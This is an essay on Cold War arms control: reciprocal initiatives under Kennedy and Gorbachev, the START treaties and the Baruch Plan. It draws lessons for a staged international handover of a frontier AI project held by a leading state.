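In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the two powers close to nuclear war. They ended it partly through a secret agreement that the United States would remove its medium-range missiles from Turkey after the Soviet Union removed its own from Cuba. Shortly before Christmas, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy that the time had come to end nuclear tests "once and for all" (American University, *JFK's AU Speech*, 2013). Negotiations on a complete test ban then stalled over inspections on each side's territory.

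In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union and the Cold War. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, he declared that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere so long as other states did not, and added, "We will not be the first to resume."

Khrushchev responded five days after Kennedy's speech by ordering a halt to the production of strategic bombers, according to Clinton St. Quarterly. Within ten days, negotiators had agreed on a hotline between Washington and Moscow. The Soviet Union also paused its tests and accepted in principle a ban that left out underground explosions, a major concession on a position it had long held. Negotiators initialled the treaty on 25 July. The next day Khrushchev told the American envoy Averell Harriman that Kennedy's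 speech was the "best statement made by any President since Roosevelt".

Supporters of GRIT cite this case most often, but it is not a clean test. Kennedy (1963) announced in the same speech that he, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had already agreed to hold test-ban talks in Moscow. His halt was also conditional on Soviet restraint. A similar step had failed before. Both powers stopped testing in 1958 to help negotiations, but the talks broke down over inspections and the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, soon followed by the United States. By 1963 the missile crisis had frightened both leaders, and they were communicating better. Leaving out underground tests also avoided the quarrel over inspections. Kennedy's speech probably sped up an agreement that both already wanted.

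It is also unclear whether Kennedy was following Osgood. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, said in the 1980s that he had only recently heard of GRIT, and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. However, Bidgood found that the guide to Kennedy's papers lists Osgood's *An Alternative to War or Surrender* in two boxes. One entry is for a copy sent by a man from Ann Arbor, Michigan. The book therefore reached the White House, but that does not show that Kennedy or any of his advisers read it. Osgood did not join an advisory board of the government's arms control agency until 1964, after the speech.

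### Why the exchange stopped

By the autumn of 1963 the exchange of public gestures was stalling. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who called the episode "the Kennedy experiment", thought it had succeeded too well. Hopes for further Soviet-American measures were high, West Germany and other allies were objecting more and more bitterly, and an election year was approaching. Some Americans had been uneasy from the start. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the *Columbus Dispatch* called the June speech an "appeasement cue".

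The Soviet Union had also begun to offer its own initiatives. Washington then had to either reciprocate and risk losing control of the process, or spoil the new mood. An AI leader could face the same difficulty if an eager partner offered more than the leader had planned to answer. A timetable both sides had accepted beforehand would reduce the pressure to improvise but would give up some of GRIT's flexibility.

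Quieter steps continued for another year. After private talks, both powers froze their military budgets, cut actual or planned production of material for nuclear weapons, and withdrew about 20,000 Soviet and 14,000 American troops from the two Germanies. These steps were conditional too. Critics of détente had not managed to end them, but the steps ended because Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964 and the United States escalated the war in Vietnam, an unrelated conflict, in 1965.

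In 1963, neither side gave up anything it could not restore. Clinton St. Quarterly judges that many of the gestures mattered more psychologically than strategically, and that neither party closed off any future option. Either power could have restarted its bomber factories or its tests, and underground testing continued legally. The exchange shows that reversible steps can improve relations within weeks, but it ended long before either side had to consider an irreversible one.

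### Gorbachev's initiatives, 1985 to 1989

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985 and that July announced a halt to nuclear tests. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. According to Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff's *Personality, Unilateralism, or Bullying*, the political scientist Alexander George thought the halt too conditional to count as GRIT.

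Gorbachev also continued a Soviet halt to tests of anti-satellite weapons and asked the United States to match it. The Reagan administration responded by testing one in 1985. The next year, Congress cut off funding for American tests against objects in space as long as the Soviet Union maintained its halt, and it continued to reciprocate in some form until 1995. A legislature can therefore reciprocate an initiative even when the president refuses.

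The largest initiative came on 7 December 1988, when Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 within two years, whatever happened in the talks on conventional forces. It would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary by 1991 and disband them. In all, Soviet forces in those countries would lose 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks. In 14 years of negotiations, NATO had never asked for withdrawals that large. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that if the Soviet Union carried out the cuts, the threat of a surprise conventional attack on Western Europe would effectively disappear.

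Gorbachev did not wait for an equivalent reply. Other members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, announced cuts of their own. The alliance published data on its forces that NATO had sought for years, and agreed to eliminate its advantage in tanks and artillery. Bunn and Holloway classify this as persistent GRIT, and think it had more important long-term results than any other initiative they studied.

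The West responded more slowly and gave less. In May 1989 NATO offered to negotiate limits on combat aircraft and helicopters, which it had previously refused to discuss. It later dropped a new short-range nuclear missile planned for Germany, and in July 1990 it promised to treat nuclear weapons as a last resort. Soviet generals complained publicly that this was inadequate, especially because NATO would not discuss naval forces, where it was furthest ahead. Many of those who thought Gorbachev had given away too much supported the attempted coup of August 1991. GRIT may require a leader to persist without an adequate reply, but domestic opponents may not accept this.

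Moscow could in principle have formed new tank divisions, just as it had raised troop levels again after Khrushchev's fall, but it could not easily have restored its position in Eastern Europe. Communist governments in East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Romania collapsed in late 1989, and the Soviet Union agreed to remove all its forces from Czechoslovakia and Hungary. Returning the divisions would then have required an invasion. A treaty signed in November 1990 added inspections and binding limits.

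In this case, partly reversible steps led to an irreversible result because Gorbachev set off political changes he could no longer control, not because anyone had planned to exchange a final, permanent concession. An AI leader that knew this history might hesitate to make even a transfer that seemed modest, since it could lose more control than it had agreed to share.

### Why Washington believed some moves and dismissed others

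Kydd explains the American reaction by what each move cost. Walsh (2007), in *Do States Play Signaling Games?*, summarises his evidence, which Kydd drew from political leaders, commentators and newspaper editorials across a wide range of opinion. The 1985 proposals to stop nuclear tests and the deployment of intermediate-range missiles had little effect on American beliefs, because a hostile Soviet Union could have made them at little risk. Later moves had a large effect:

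- Moscow accepted the American demand to eliminate intermediate-range missiles altogether, in a treaty signed in December 1987.
- It withdrew from Afghanistan.
- It cut its conventional forces without waiting for NATO.
- It accepted the anti-communist revolutions in Eastern Europe.

A state that still wanted to dominate Europe would have found these acts much more damaging than one that wanted to end the confrontation.

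Khrushchev's earlier troop cuts are harder to explain. Between 1953 and 1961 he reduced the Soviet armed forces by more than two million men, four times the reduction Gorbachev announced in 1988. The Eisenhower administration called one such cut militarily insignificant in a nuclear age and said that economic conditions had forced Moscow to make it. If a large sacrifice were enough to persuade a rival government, cuts of that size should have changed some minds in Washington.

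Kydd's theory can partly explain this, since Khrushchev kept his missiles, the weapon he boasted about most, whereas Gorbachev removed tank divisions from positions from which they could have attacked. Khrushchev also told the West that communism would "bury" capitalism while he was sending soldiers home. In his rules, Osgood warned against mixing threats with conciliation in this way.

Bowen (2021) offers a rival explanation in *Getting Your Message Across*. He argues that policymakers believe an adversary's signal when its leaders risk their own political position by acting against powerful groups at home, such as the military. Leaders can often shift the harm from a failed policy onto the population, but they can't shift the loss of their own office. Bowen tested this argument against archival records of nine Soviet attempts at reassurance and found support for it. He judges that American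 policymakers misread the Soviet troop cuts of 1956 but correctly assessed those of 1960 and 1988.

The two explanations are hard to separate in the 1980s because the same acts that weakened the Soviet army also angered its generals. The 1991 coup shows that Gorbachev was taking a real political risk, but it came too late to have persuaded anyone in 1988. American officials could have seen at the time, however, that he was overriding his own military.

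Following Kydd, partners in a handover should ask how much a step would hurt a dishonest leader. Bowen's theory suggests they should also ask which ministers, generals or companies oppose the step, and whether these opponents could bring the government down. A government at political risk is more believable, but it is also more likely to fall before it finishes the handover, and the partners' correct judgment of its intentions would then apply to a leader no longer in power.

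Reforms at home may have helped prepare for the later moves. Gorbachev freed the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile in 1986 and loosened censorship, and neither act left the Soviet Union exposed if Washington failed to respond. A suspicious state may find such reforms an easier first step than disarmament. A state leading in AI might similarly give its own courts or legislature more power over its project before giving any to foreigners.

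Walsh adds that changed beliefs do not automatically change policy. The United States agreed to restructure NATO to reassure Moscow but offered little economic help, which arguably mattered more to Gorbachev. He attributes the difference to disagreement inside the American government. President George H. W. Bush and the Democrats in Congress had similar views on political cooperation, but Bush wanted much smaller economic concessions than they did and could block theirs. Both sides in a handover would therefore need to know who can veto the next step, as well as whether the other government trusts them.

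### The pledges of 1991 and 1992

After the coup failed, Gorbachev was freer to make concessions, but his government was losing its hold on the Soviet republics. Thousands of tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range weapons for use on the battlefield or at sea, were spread across the republics. Moscow controlled these weapons less tightly than its long-range ones, and new governments might have seized them.

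Bush responded on 27 September 1991 with a broad set of withdrawals. He invited Gorbachev to reciprocate but did not make the withdrawals depend on it. Gorbachev answered eight days later with pledges that went further.

| | Bush, 27 September 1991 | Gorbachev, 5 October 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical weapons | Bring home those for artillery, short-range missiles and surface ships; leave a few hundred bombs in Western Europe | Move all from regional outposts and naval vessels to central bases |
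| Scale | More than 3,000 to dismantle and more than 1,000 to store | More than 10,000 to withdraw |
| Forces taken off alert | Long-range bombers, and the missiles due for scrapping under the START I treaty | Strategic bombers and about 500 intercontinental missiles |
| New weapons | Cancel several advanced missile programmes | Cancel certain missile programmes |

The Soviet Union dissolved in December. On 28 January 1992 Bush announced further cuts to American long-range weapons programmes. The next day the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, took over Gorbachev's commitments and made them more specific. Russia would destroy a third of its sea-based tactical weapons, half of its nuclear warheads for anti-aircraft missiles and half of its tactical air weapons.

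The main advantage of this method was speed. Bush could order the withdrawals as commander-in-chief, without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs, and neither side spent years negotiating definitions. By May 1992 Russia had collected the tactical weapons from the other former Soviet republics.

The disadvantage was that the two sides had not agreed on how many weapons existed at the start or how to check what happened to them. In early 1998, Bunn and Holloway wrote that the two countries were reportedly dismantling 1,500 to 2,000 warheads a year but still had no comprehensive agreement on verifying the numbers. Yeltsin had offered to let the International Atomic Energy Agency monitor a new store for dismantled warhead parts, but negotiations on that had not succeeded either. American officials later accused Russia of failing to keep all its pledges, which Russia denied, and outsiders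 could not settle the matter without a count from 1991.

The pledges were also fairly easy to reverse. Bush's first step was to move weapons to American soil, and he could have sent them back if Gorbachev had not responded. Dismantling takes longer to undo, but a state that keeps the nuclear material, designs and factories can build warheads again. In 2023 Russia announced that it was stationing tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus, and Congress ordered work on a new nuclear cruise missile for the American navy. But the withdrawals were close to irreversible for Ukraine, Belarus and the other new states, which could not have replaced the weapons removed from their territory.

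The speed of the exchange is less encouraging for a handover than it seems. Both governments wanted these weapons in safer places whatever the other did, and Gorbachev had started to remove them from the republics before Bush's announcement. Each also kept thousands of long-range warheads, so neither would have been defenceless if the other had hidden a few hundred tactical weapons. Partners without a frontier project would lack that protection.

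### Statistical evidence of reciprocity

These episodes became famous partly because they worked, so they may give too favourable a picture of how rivals usually behave. *Three-Way Street* (Goldstein and Freeman, 1990) instead examines the whole record of relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China from 1948 to 1989.

They used three sets of events data. Researchers build such a set by going through public reports of what governments did to each other, scoring each act on a scale from hostile to cooperative, and adding up the scores for each period. With three countries, there are six series, such as American behaviour towards China and Chinese behaviour towards the United States.

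Goldstein and Freeman analysed the series with vector autoregression, which predicts each one from its own past values and those of the others. If American behaviour towards Moscow depends only on earlier American behaviour, Washington is following routine, but if earlier Soviet behaviour improves the prediction, Washington seems to be responding to Moscow.

An earlier study of the United States, the Soviet Union and China found that the three powers reciprocated each other's behaviour, and that relations had improved in the preceding decades in a pattern of "two steps forward, one step back". *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations* (1991), a later article by the same researchers, described their behaviour as a fairly stable mix of reciprocity and bureaucratic routine. The effect of a friendly act also depended on which power made it and which received it.

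A single friendly gesture has little effect when governments tend to repeat their own past behavior. In an example with invented numbers, each government's friendliness in a given month equals half of its own from the month before plus a fifth of the other's. If one government makes a single gesture worth 10 points, the other responds with 2 points in each of the next two months and about 1.6 in the third, and the response then fades. If the initiator keeps its friendliness at 10 points every month, the other side's climbs to 4 and stays there until the initiator stops.

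Schneider and colleagues report that Goldstein and Freeman, who simulated different strategies, similarly found that a version of GRIT with steadily growing cooperation did best, and that an extended series of initiatives improved relations for as long as it continued. Bunn and Holloway draw the same lesson from quantitative studies, in which GRIT worked much better than tit-for-tat because a single friendly act rarely overcame the other side's inertia. These findings support Osgood's advice to persist, but they also imply that the benefit may fade when the initiatives end, unless the steps have by then changed what each side can do.

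Data from public sources miss private letters and secret bargains, such as the one over the missiles in Turkey. Bunn and Holloway believe that secret talks preceded all the successful conditional initiatives of the 1960s, so some replies that look spontaneous may have been agreed in advance.

Average patterns also do not show what caused the thaw of the 1980s. Schneider and colleagues pointed out that *Three-Way Street* did not test this statistically, and they tried to do so with an updated set of events from 1948 to 1989. They looked for shifts in Soviet behaviour towards the United States that coincided with Gorbachev's accession, his arms control initiatives, or American pressure under President Reagan. Gorbachev's accession had the clearest effect, and American pressure seemed to contribute less. The accession made unilateral initiatives possible, but hostile behaviour cancelled out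 the effect of those initiatives.

They acknowledge that their method can't fully separate a leader from his policies, because Gorbachev's initiatives followed from his coming to power. Still, the result suggests that a long handover would depend a great deal on who governs.

### Soviet weakness as an explanation

Another explanation is that reciprocity hardly mattered because Gorbachev had to retreat whatever the West did. The Soviet economy was stagnating, and the arms race consumed a large share of its output. The political scientist Condoleezza Rice argued in 1990 that he had few options from the beginning and tried to make a virtue of weakness. Schneider and colleagues did not test the effect of economic decline, which they said would require studies of long-term trends.

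The exchange was one-sided, which supports this view. Gorbachev kept making concessions even though NATO's replies disappointed his military. A government responding mainly to Western friendliness would presumably have slowed down. Economic need also helps to explain why he wanted to cut the army at all.

Economic weakness explains the form of the cuts less well. A state that merely needed to save money could have demanded something in return, yet Gorbachev gave up more than NATO had asked for and did so outside the negotiations. Economic pressure also played a large part in Khrushchev's troop cuts, which led to no lasting accommodation. A slow decline also can't easily account for a sharp change soon after Gorbachev took office. Weakness probably made a retreat likely, while Gorbachev's choices determined how fast and how generous it was. Reciprocity best explains the Western side, where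 governments that had dismissed his early proposals changed their policies after he carried out others that required larger Soviet sacrifices.

Gorbachev was giving up things that were becoming harder to afford, so he gained less each year by keeping them. An AI leader whose project keeps improving would gain more each year by holding on to it.

The closest Cold War parallel is the United States in 1991, which was growing stronger relative to the Soviet Union when it made its pledges. But the tactical weapons it withdrew had lost much of their purpose as Soviet armies left central Europe, and it kept the long-range arsenal that its security depended on.

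## Phased nuclear reductions under START and its successors

Bush and Gorbachev signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) on 31 July 1991, two months before they exchanged their unverified pledges on tactical weapons. The treaty covered long-range weapons and, unlike the pledges, included an agreed count, a timetable and inspections. The Soviet Union dissolved before the treaty took effect, so its successor states had to join the treaty and arrange for Russia to receive or destroy their warheads. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I)* (2022), the treaty entered into force in 1994, the cuts ended in 2001 and the treaty expired in 2009.

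### Three phases over seven years

START I limited warheads and the vehicles that carry them, which are land-based missiles, submarine missiles and heavy bombers. The text, which the U.S. Department of State published as *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, sets these ceilings for each side:

| Time after entry into force | Missiles and bombers | Warheads | Warheads on missiles |
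|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2,100 | 9,150 | 8,050 |
| 5 years | 1,900 | 7,950 | 6,750 |
| 7 years | 1,600 | 6,000 | 4,900 |

Each ceiling applied from its deadline "and thereafter", so a side that had come down to 7,950 warheads could not go back up to 9,000 before the next deadline. The cuts to the warhead ceiling also grew, from 1,200 between the third and fifth years to 1,950 between the fifth and seventh. A large final cut is reasonable if both sides' incentives stay roughly constant, but it was the worst arrangement in the seven-step illustration, where the leader's temptation kept growing.

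Washington worried most about the Soviet SS-18, a heavy land-based missile with ten warheads. *Negotiating Primacy* (Cameron, 2025) recounts that Gorbachev agreed in 1986 to halve the number of SS-18s from 308 to 154. PNND's summary of the treaty mentions a side letter in which Moscow promised to eliminate 22 SS-18 launchers a year for seven years, a total of 154. Because the cuts were annual, Washington would not have had to wait three years for a deadline to learn that Moscow had stopped.

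The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits START I with dismantling 80% of the world's strategic nuclear weapons by 2001. That figure is hard to reconcile with the treaty's ceilings, because the final limit is only about a third below the first, and the negotiators had been aiming for a cut of about half.

### How each side checked the other

The treaty assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, because counting the warheads on every missile would have been impractical. Inspectors could check that individual missiles carried no more than that number.

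Each side first declared what it had and where. It then had to notify the other of changes, including movements of weapons, test flights and planned eliminations. The messages went through special centres that had to acknowledge them within an hour.

Each side could check much of this by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them. Up to seven times a year, each side could ask the other to move into the open the bombers at a chosen base or some of its mobile missile launchers. The display had to begin within 12 hours of the request and continue until 18 hours after it.

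Inspectors could visit declared sites to check the original data and later updates, count the warheads on a missile, and confirm that closed facilities had stayed closed. They could also visit places where they suspected secret assembly of mobile missiles, and permanently monitor the factories that made them. Mobile missiles received this extra attention because they are easier to hide than missiles in silos.

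The treaty also required each side to broadcast the measurements its missiles transmitted during test flights without encryption and to hand over the recordings afterwards, with exceptions for up to eleven flights a year. Among other things, the data helped the other side judge how many warheads a missile could release. This mattered because a new type of missile normally counted as carrying the largest number it had released in tests.

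A launcher, bomber or mobile missile counted against the limits until its owner had destroyed or converted it by an agreed procedure that the other side could verify. The owner had to destroy silos in place, but it could disable missiles from silos and submarines however it chose, and it did not have to destroy warheads. If it took more than two warheads off a missile, it had to destroy the platform that held them and fit a new one, so that it could not simply put the old load back.

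These methods suited objects that are large, few and slow to build, and a model's weights are none of these.

### What a halt would have left

Either side could withdraw from the treaty on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests. In a crisis, a side could also disperse its forces and suspend inspections and eliminations until the dispersal ended. Any weapons it had not yet eliminated would still count as part of its arsenal.

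Neither side would have been much worse off if the other had stopped cutting. Suppose that early in the last phase one side kept cutting at an even pace while the other secretly stopped, and nobody noticed for six months. The honest side would be about 490 warheads behind, or 6% of the previous ceiling, and would still have more than 7,000. Gorbachev told his colleagues in 1987 that the country was protected by the certainty of an unacceptable retaliatory strike, and that if they started counting rifle against rifle they could "forget about building socialism".

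If the reductions had stopped at any point, neither side would therefore have been more than slightly worse off than if they had never begun. Any staged process should meet this test. START I met it because both sides held the same kind of asset and reduced it together, each in return for the other's cuts.

A handover begins with one side holding everything. Suppose the leader transfers a tenth of its original computing power at each of five stages, until each side has half. If the process stops after two stages, the leader still has four times as much as its partners, who may already have given up machines, money or projects of their own. If a frontier project needs at least 30% of the total, their 20% is too little to run one. The third stage gives them enough, and the leader may then be the side that regrets having started.

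Partners could hold back an asset of their own, such as chip-making machines, until late in the process, but the two sides would have to agree on its value. American and Soviet negotiators spent nine years on the details, even though they could compare warheads with warheads.

### Equal ceilings and American advantage

Equal numbers can also be misleading. Many historians treat START I as a compromise based on "strategic stability", a condition in which neither side gains by striking first because the other could still retaliate. Cameron argues that the treaty did not reconcile the two sides' views of stability, and that the United States used the term to tilt the nuclear balance in its favour.

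The Soviet and American arsenals had different structures. By American estimates, in 1980 the Soviet Union had 75% of its strategic warheads on land-based missiles, which an accurate first strike could destroy in their silos. The United States had 24% of its warheads on such missiles and 50% on submarines, which are hard to find. The Reagan administration described large land-based missiles as the main source of instability and said little about the growing accuracy of its own submarine and cruise missiles. Limits that singled out land-based missiles would force Moscow to restructure its arsenal but leave the American one mostly unchanged. Admiral Crowe told Reagan, "We want to affect their force structure."

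Cameron compares what each side wanted in 1985 with the final treaty.

| Issue | Soviet position in 1985 | Outcome in 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | Limit it together with offensive weapons | No new limits |
| Heavy land-based missiles | No special restrictions | Cut by half |
| Long-range cruise missiles on ships and submarines | Ban | Up to 880 nuclear ones each, outside the main limits and unverified |
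| Long-range cruise missiles on bombers | Ban | Allowed, and only partly counted |
| Mobile land-based missiles | Allow | Allowed, with restrictions on where they could go |

The counting rules hid part of the imbalance. An American B-52 bomber could carry 20 cruise missiles but counted as 10 warheads. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as a single warhead, however many bombs it carried. An internal Soviet analysis concluded that under a nominal limit of 6,000 warheads, the United States could deploy 8,336 and the Soviet Union 7,380. American officials privately expected a wider gap, of about 9,500 to 7,000.

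Gorbachev knew he was giving more than he got, and complained that American concessions were "just sunflower seeds". He accepted the terms partly because he thought small advantages meant nothing between two countries that could destroy each other. He also hoped that large concessions would bring large ones in return, as Osgood's theory might have led him to expect. By 1991 he needed Western money, and he hurried to settle the last disputes before a meeting of the G7, the group of rich industrial countries. Cameron thinks the United States prevailed because it could hold out longer. This fits the bargaining model in which the side that loses less by waiting gets the better terms.

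His evidence on the terms is strong, but the two sides' aims overlapped more than the table suggests. Experts in the Soviet foreign ministry also considered the silo-based missiles dangerously vulnerable and wanted to shift towards mobile missiles, submarines and bombers, which the treaty allowed. The imbalance also does not mean that the phases failed, since 7,000 warheads were more than enough to deter an attack. A phased deal can apparently survive lopsided terms if the weaker party keeps enough to protect itself.

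Partners in a handover could also count the wrong thing. START I limited the number of launchers but left the United States free to make its missiles more accurate. A ceiling on the leader's chips would similarly leave it free to improve its methods, so it could do more with the same number of chips each year.

### START II and the quarrel over missile defence

START II, signed in 1993, went further. It would have eliminated all heavy land-based missiles and all land-based missiles with more than one warhead, while submarine-based missiles could still carry several. The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, as reproduced by Interkomitet, fits its first stage to START I's seven-year timetable. By the end of those seven years, each side was to come down to between 3,800 and 4,250 warheads, or fewer if it chose. The final limit was 3,500.

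START II never entered into force, and missile defence, the issue on which Gorbachev had given way in START I, helped to end it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range missiles. Moscow had wanted new limits on such defences as a condition of START I, but it got none and issued a statement that an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty could be grounds for abandoning START I. On 13 December 2001 the United States gave notice that it was withdrawing from the ABM Treaty, citing missile threats from other countries. President Vladimir Putin responded by denouncing START II.

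Russia stayed in START I, although it had reserved the right to leave. The cuts under that treaty were already complete, so leaving would have gained Russia little and ended the inspections. The START II cuts were still to come, and they would have removed the core of Russia's land-based force just as the United States became free to build defences against whatever remained. This change came from outside the reduction schedule, but it made the next phase less safe for Russia, and Russia refused to proceed.

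Putin still agreed to lower numbers in the Moscow Treaty of 2002, which limited each country to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads. The treaty relied on START I for inspections, and either party could leave on three months' notice. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control*, the United States took warheads off its missiles but kept most of the launchers it had planned to keep under START II. Russia eliminated many of its missiles and submarines. When START I expired in 2009, the inspections lapsed, and more than a year passed before another treaty replaced them.

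### New START and the end of the limits

That treaty was New START, which the two presidents signed in Prague in April 2010 and which took effect on 5 February 2011. According to the Quincy Institute, the treaty allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in all, including those not in use. Each bomber counted as one warhead even if it carried many more.

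Inspections were the first part of the treaty to fail. Over the treaty's life the two sides carried out more than 300 inspections and exchanged more than 24,000 notifications, but inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to resume them, complaining that its inspectors had trouble getting visas and that the American conditions were one-sided. Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty on 21 February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, though both countries said they would keep to the numerical limits. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024, which was hard to confirm without inspections.

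In September 2025 the Kremlin offered to observe New START's limits for another year, without verification. Trump told a reporter that this "sounds like a good idea to me", but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an American response, Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. That left the two largest nuclear powers with no binding limits on their long-range weapons. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, but any such deal produced no further agreement. The Russian newspaper Kommersant wrote in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that by August Moscow saw no point in proposing further initiatives.

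Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association reported in *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) that their statement contained no steps towards limits. It saw one possible opening, because Xi did not repeat China's usual position that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it will negotiate. The association's editorial of the same month, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), noted that there were still no negotiations in any format and proposed freezing the size of all three countries' arsenals and those of Britain and France.

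### Agreements that states can leave

Rodgers and Williams (2023) describe a dilemma behind this history in *The Irreversibility Paradox*. States give up weapons only if the other side's cuts will last. But they want to be able to rearm themselves if the world becomes more dangerous, so they sign only agreements they can leave. Nearly every arms control treaty has a withdrawal clause like the one in START I. In 1987 the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee urged Reagan to insist on one in the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, fearing that the United States might one day need such missiles against Soviet tanks.

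Rodgers and Williams examined six agreements and concluded, somewhat to their surprise, that the more flexible ones lasted longer. They suggest that legislators find such agreements easier to accept and that governments can adapt them as conditions change.

Their cases give this conclusion only modest support. Most of the treaties contain the same withdrawal clause, so the clause cannot explain why some outlived others. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles had no end date and lasted about three decades, while New START had an end date and lasted 15 years. Of the six agreements, they consider only the ban on biological weapons to be in force and working fairly well. That ban has no formal verification, and the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme in breach of it for years. A treaty can last because it requires little of its parties, or because nobody can prove that one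 of them is breaking it.

Another case shows that parties can disagree about what counts as irreversible. Russia and the United States agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes each of plutonium from their weapons programmes by turning it into reactor fuel. The American fuel plant went far over budget, and the Obama administration decided to dilute the plutonium and bury it instead. Russia objected that someone could dig up and recover the plutonium, and suspended the agreement. An AI leader could face a similar complaint if it promised to delete its copy of a model, since its partners might suspect that it had kept a backup.

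START I was not among the six cases, but it suggests a way to ease the dilemma. Rodgers and Williams distinguish between how hard it is to leave an agreement and how hard it is to undo what was done under it. START I's terms made it easy to leave, but its completed cuts were hard to undo. A government could sign knowing that it could refuse the next phase, while the other side knew that the completed phases would stand. A handover agreement could likewise let either side stop future transfers but not take back earlier ones.

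### Launchers that stayed destroyed

Some of the reductions made under START and its successors outlasted the treaties, because their expiry did not bring back the launchers that the two countries had destroyed. The options for expanding the arsenals that governments and analysts discussed in 2026 mostly involve equipment that still exists. The War Zone's *What The Sunset Of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* lists more warheads on Minuteman III missiles, nuclear weapons for dozens of B-52s that had lost the ability to carry them, and extra missiles on submarines. The extra submarine missiles would go in launch tubes that the navy had disabled to comply with New START, TRT World reports. Russia could add hundreds of warheads to its deployed missiles, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026).

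By contrast, these lists do not include the MX, the largest American land-based missile, which arms treaties led the United States to retire by 2005. Either country could build new missiles and silos, but that would take years and the other would probably notice. Governments can quickly undo only the cuts in which they stored warheads or disabled equipment, as the United States did under the Moscow Treaty.

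Physical destruction may not be the only reason the reductions have lasted. Pavel Podvig, an arms control specialist, told Rodgers and Williams in an interview that the halt in plutonium production has lasted because the nuclear powers do not need more plutonium. The same may be true of many launchers, which neither country had much reason to replace in the 1990s and 2000s. The treaties ended too recently to show what each country will build without them. An AI leader would face a growing temptation to reverse its concessions, a pressure that neither country faced with most of the launchers it destroyed.

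Ending an agreement does not take back a shared copy of a model's weights or restore a destroyed silo. But the copy may lose its value much sooner than the destruction of a missile stops mattering. The Minuteman III entered service in 1970 and is still part of the American arsenal, so eliminating a missile can matter for half a century. A copied model may fall behind the frontier within a year, and the leader could regain its advantage by keeping the next model for itself.

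## Staged transfers of control: the Baruch Plan, Intelsat and the Panama Canal

A handover of a frontier AI project would begin with one state in control and others waiting for a share, unlike START I, under which two powers with similar arsenals cut them side by side. The United States has been in roughly that controlling position at least three times. In 1946 it offered to place atomic energy under an international authority. In 1964 it took a controlling share of a new satellite organisation and promised to renegotiate the terms later, and in 1977 it agreed to give the Panama Canal to Panama. All three offers involved stages. The atomic plan never began, but the other two transfers were completed.

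### The atomic schedule of 1946

At the end of the Second World War the United States was the only country with atomic weapons. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose a system of international control. The commission was to work in stages, and completing each one would "develop the necessary confidence of the world" before the next began. Osgood later gave much the same justification for small steps.

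The American offer grew out of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer, Thomas and colleagues, 1946), written by five consultants to the State Department, among them J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory. The report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would do all the dangerous work. No country would own bombs, the material for them or the plants that made it. The authority would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium. It would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries, so that none would gain a great advantage by seizing those on its territory.

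Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman had appointed as the American delegate, presented an amended version to the commission on 14 June 1946. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he estimated that a country that seized a plant might build a bomb in 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He therefore wanted swift punishment for violators, with no Security Council veto to protect them.

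Barnard and colleagues fixed only the first step, which was for the authority to find and control the raw materials, because nothing else could work until it did. They left most of the remaining order to negotiation because the order would affect whether governments accepted the plan but not whether the plan could work. The outline below combines their stages with Baruch's conditions.

| Stage | Knowledge the United States would release | Plants and materials |
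|---|---|---|
| Talks in the UN commission | Theory and general description, mostly about peaceful uses | No transfers |
| The authority starts work | Everything about raw materials, including practical know-how | The authority surveys uranium and thorium and takes control of them |
| Later stages, in an order to be negotiated | Whatever the authority needs for each new activity, early enough for it to plan | The plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, the Los Alamos laboratory, stocks of bomb material |
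| Once the whole system of control works | Any remaining know-how | The United States stops making bombs and disposes of those it has |

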